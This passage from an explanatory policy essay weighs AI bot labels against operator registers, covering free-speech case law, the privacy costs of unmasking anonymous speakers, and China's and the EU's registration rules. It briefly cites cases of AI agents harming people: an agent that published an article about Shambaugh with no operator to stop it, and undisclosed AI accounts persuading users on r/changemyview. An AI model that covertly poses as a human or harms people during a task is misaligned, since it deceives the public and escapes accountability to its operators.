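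Free speech is a stronger objection to bot labels in the United States than in Europe. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required names on political leaflets, because anonymity protects unpopular speakers. A bot label reveals much less than a name, but it is still compelled speech, and courts accept compulsory factual notices more readily in advertising than in politics. The memecoin promoter's label is therefore easier to defend in court than the nurse's, even though hidden political agents may be the greater worry. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because it required a label so large that it could ruin a parody.

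Enforcement can also expose the identities of people who never used a bot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of SB 1001 that would have made platforms investigate reports of bots. Someone accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made a similar argument in *Regulating Bot Speech*. Passkeys and services like World ID reduce this risk because they don't require a name, but they can't show who or what wrote a post.

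### Identifying the operator

Some of the harm agents have caused would have been easier to deal with if people had known who ran the agents. Shambaugh needed a person who could switch the agent off and correct the article. Readers of The Wire by Acutus would have learned more from the funder's name than from an "AI-generated" notice.

US courts already have a way to identify anonymous speakers. Shambaugh could have sued "John Doe" and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's email address and connection records. Many courts first require the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. New Jersey's *Dendrite* case set out this test in 2001. The test protects critics from companies that want to unmask them, but it makes the process slow and expensive, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address.

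A register could make this faster. The operator would prove their identity to the platform or an independent body when setting up the agent, and the public would see only a code. A court could order the release of the operator's name under a test like *Dendrite*'s. If all of one operator's agents carried the same code, readers could also see that 50 apparently independent accounts belonged to one person, which an ordinary AI label would not show.

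None of the disclosure laws described here creates such a register. The AI Act has a public database, but it covers systems in high-risk fields such as employment and policing, including some that their providers have judged not to be high-risk. China comes closest, because it requires people to give platforms their real identity before posting, and requires services whose algorithms can shape public opinion to file details with the government. This also shows the danger of a register, since a government could use it to identify dissidents who use agents to translate and publish criticism, as well as the operators of fraudulent agents.

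A register would also be a target for hackers, and Moltbook's exposed database shows how carelessly a new site can handle credentials. Malicious operators could register under a stolen name or pay someone else to register for them. Requiring registration only for accounts that send unsolicited messages, promote assets or are run in large numbers would exempt most hobbyists, but platforms would still have to find the operators who didn't register.

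Registration records who is responsible for an agent, while a label shows readers that it is software. People on r/changemyview would still not have known they were talking to software if the accounts had carried only a code linked to a university's sealed record. Shambaugh could not have learned from an AI label who was running the agent.
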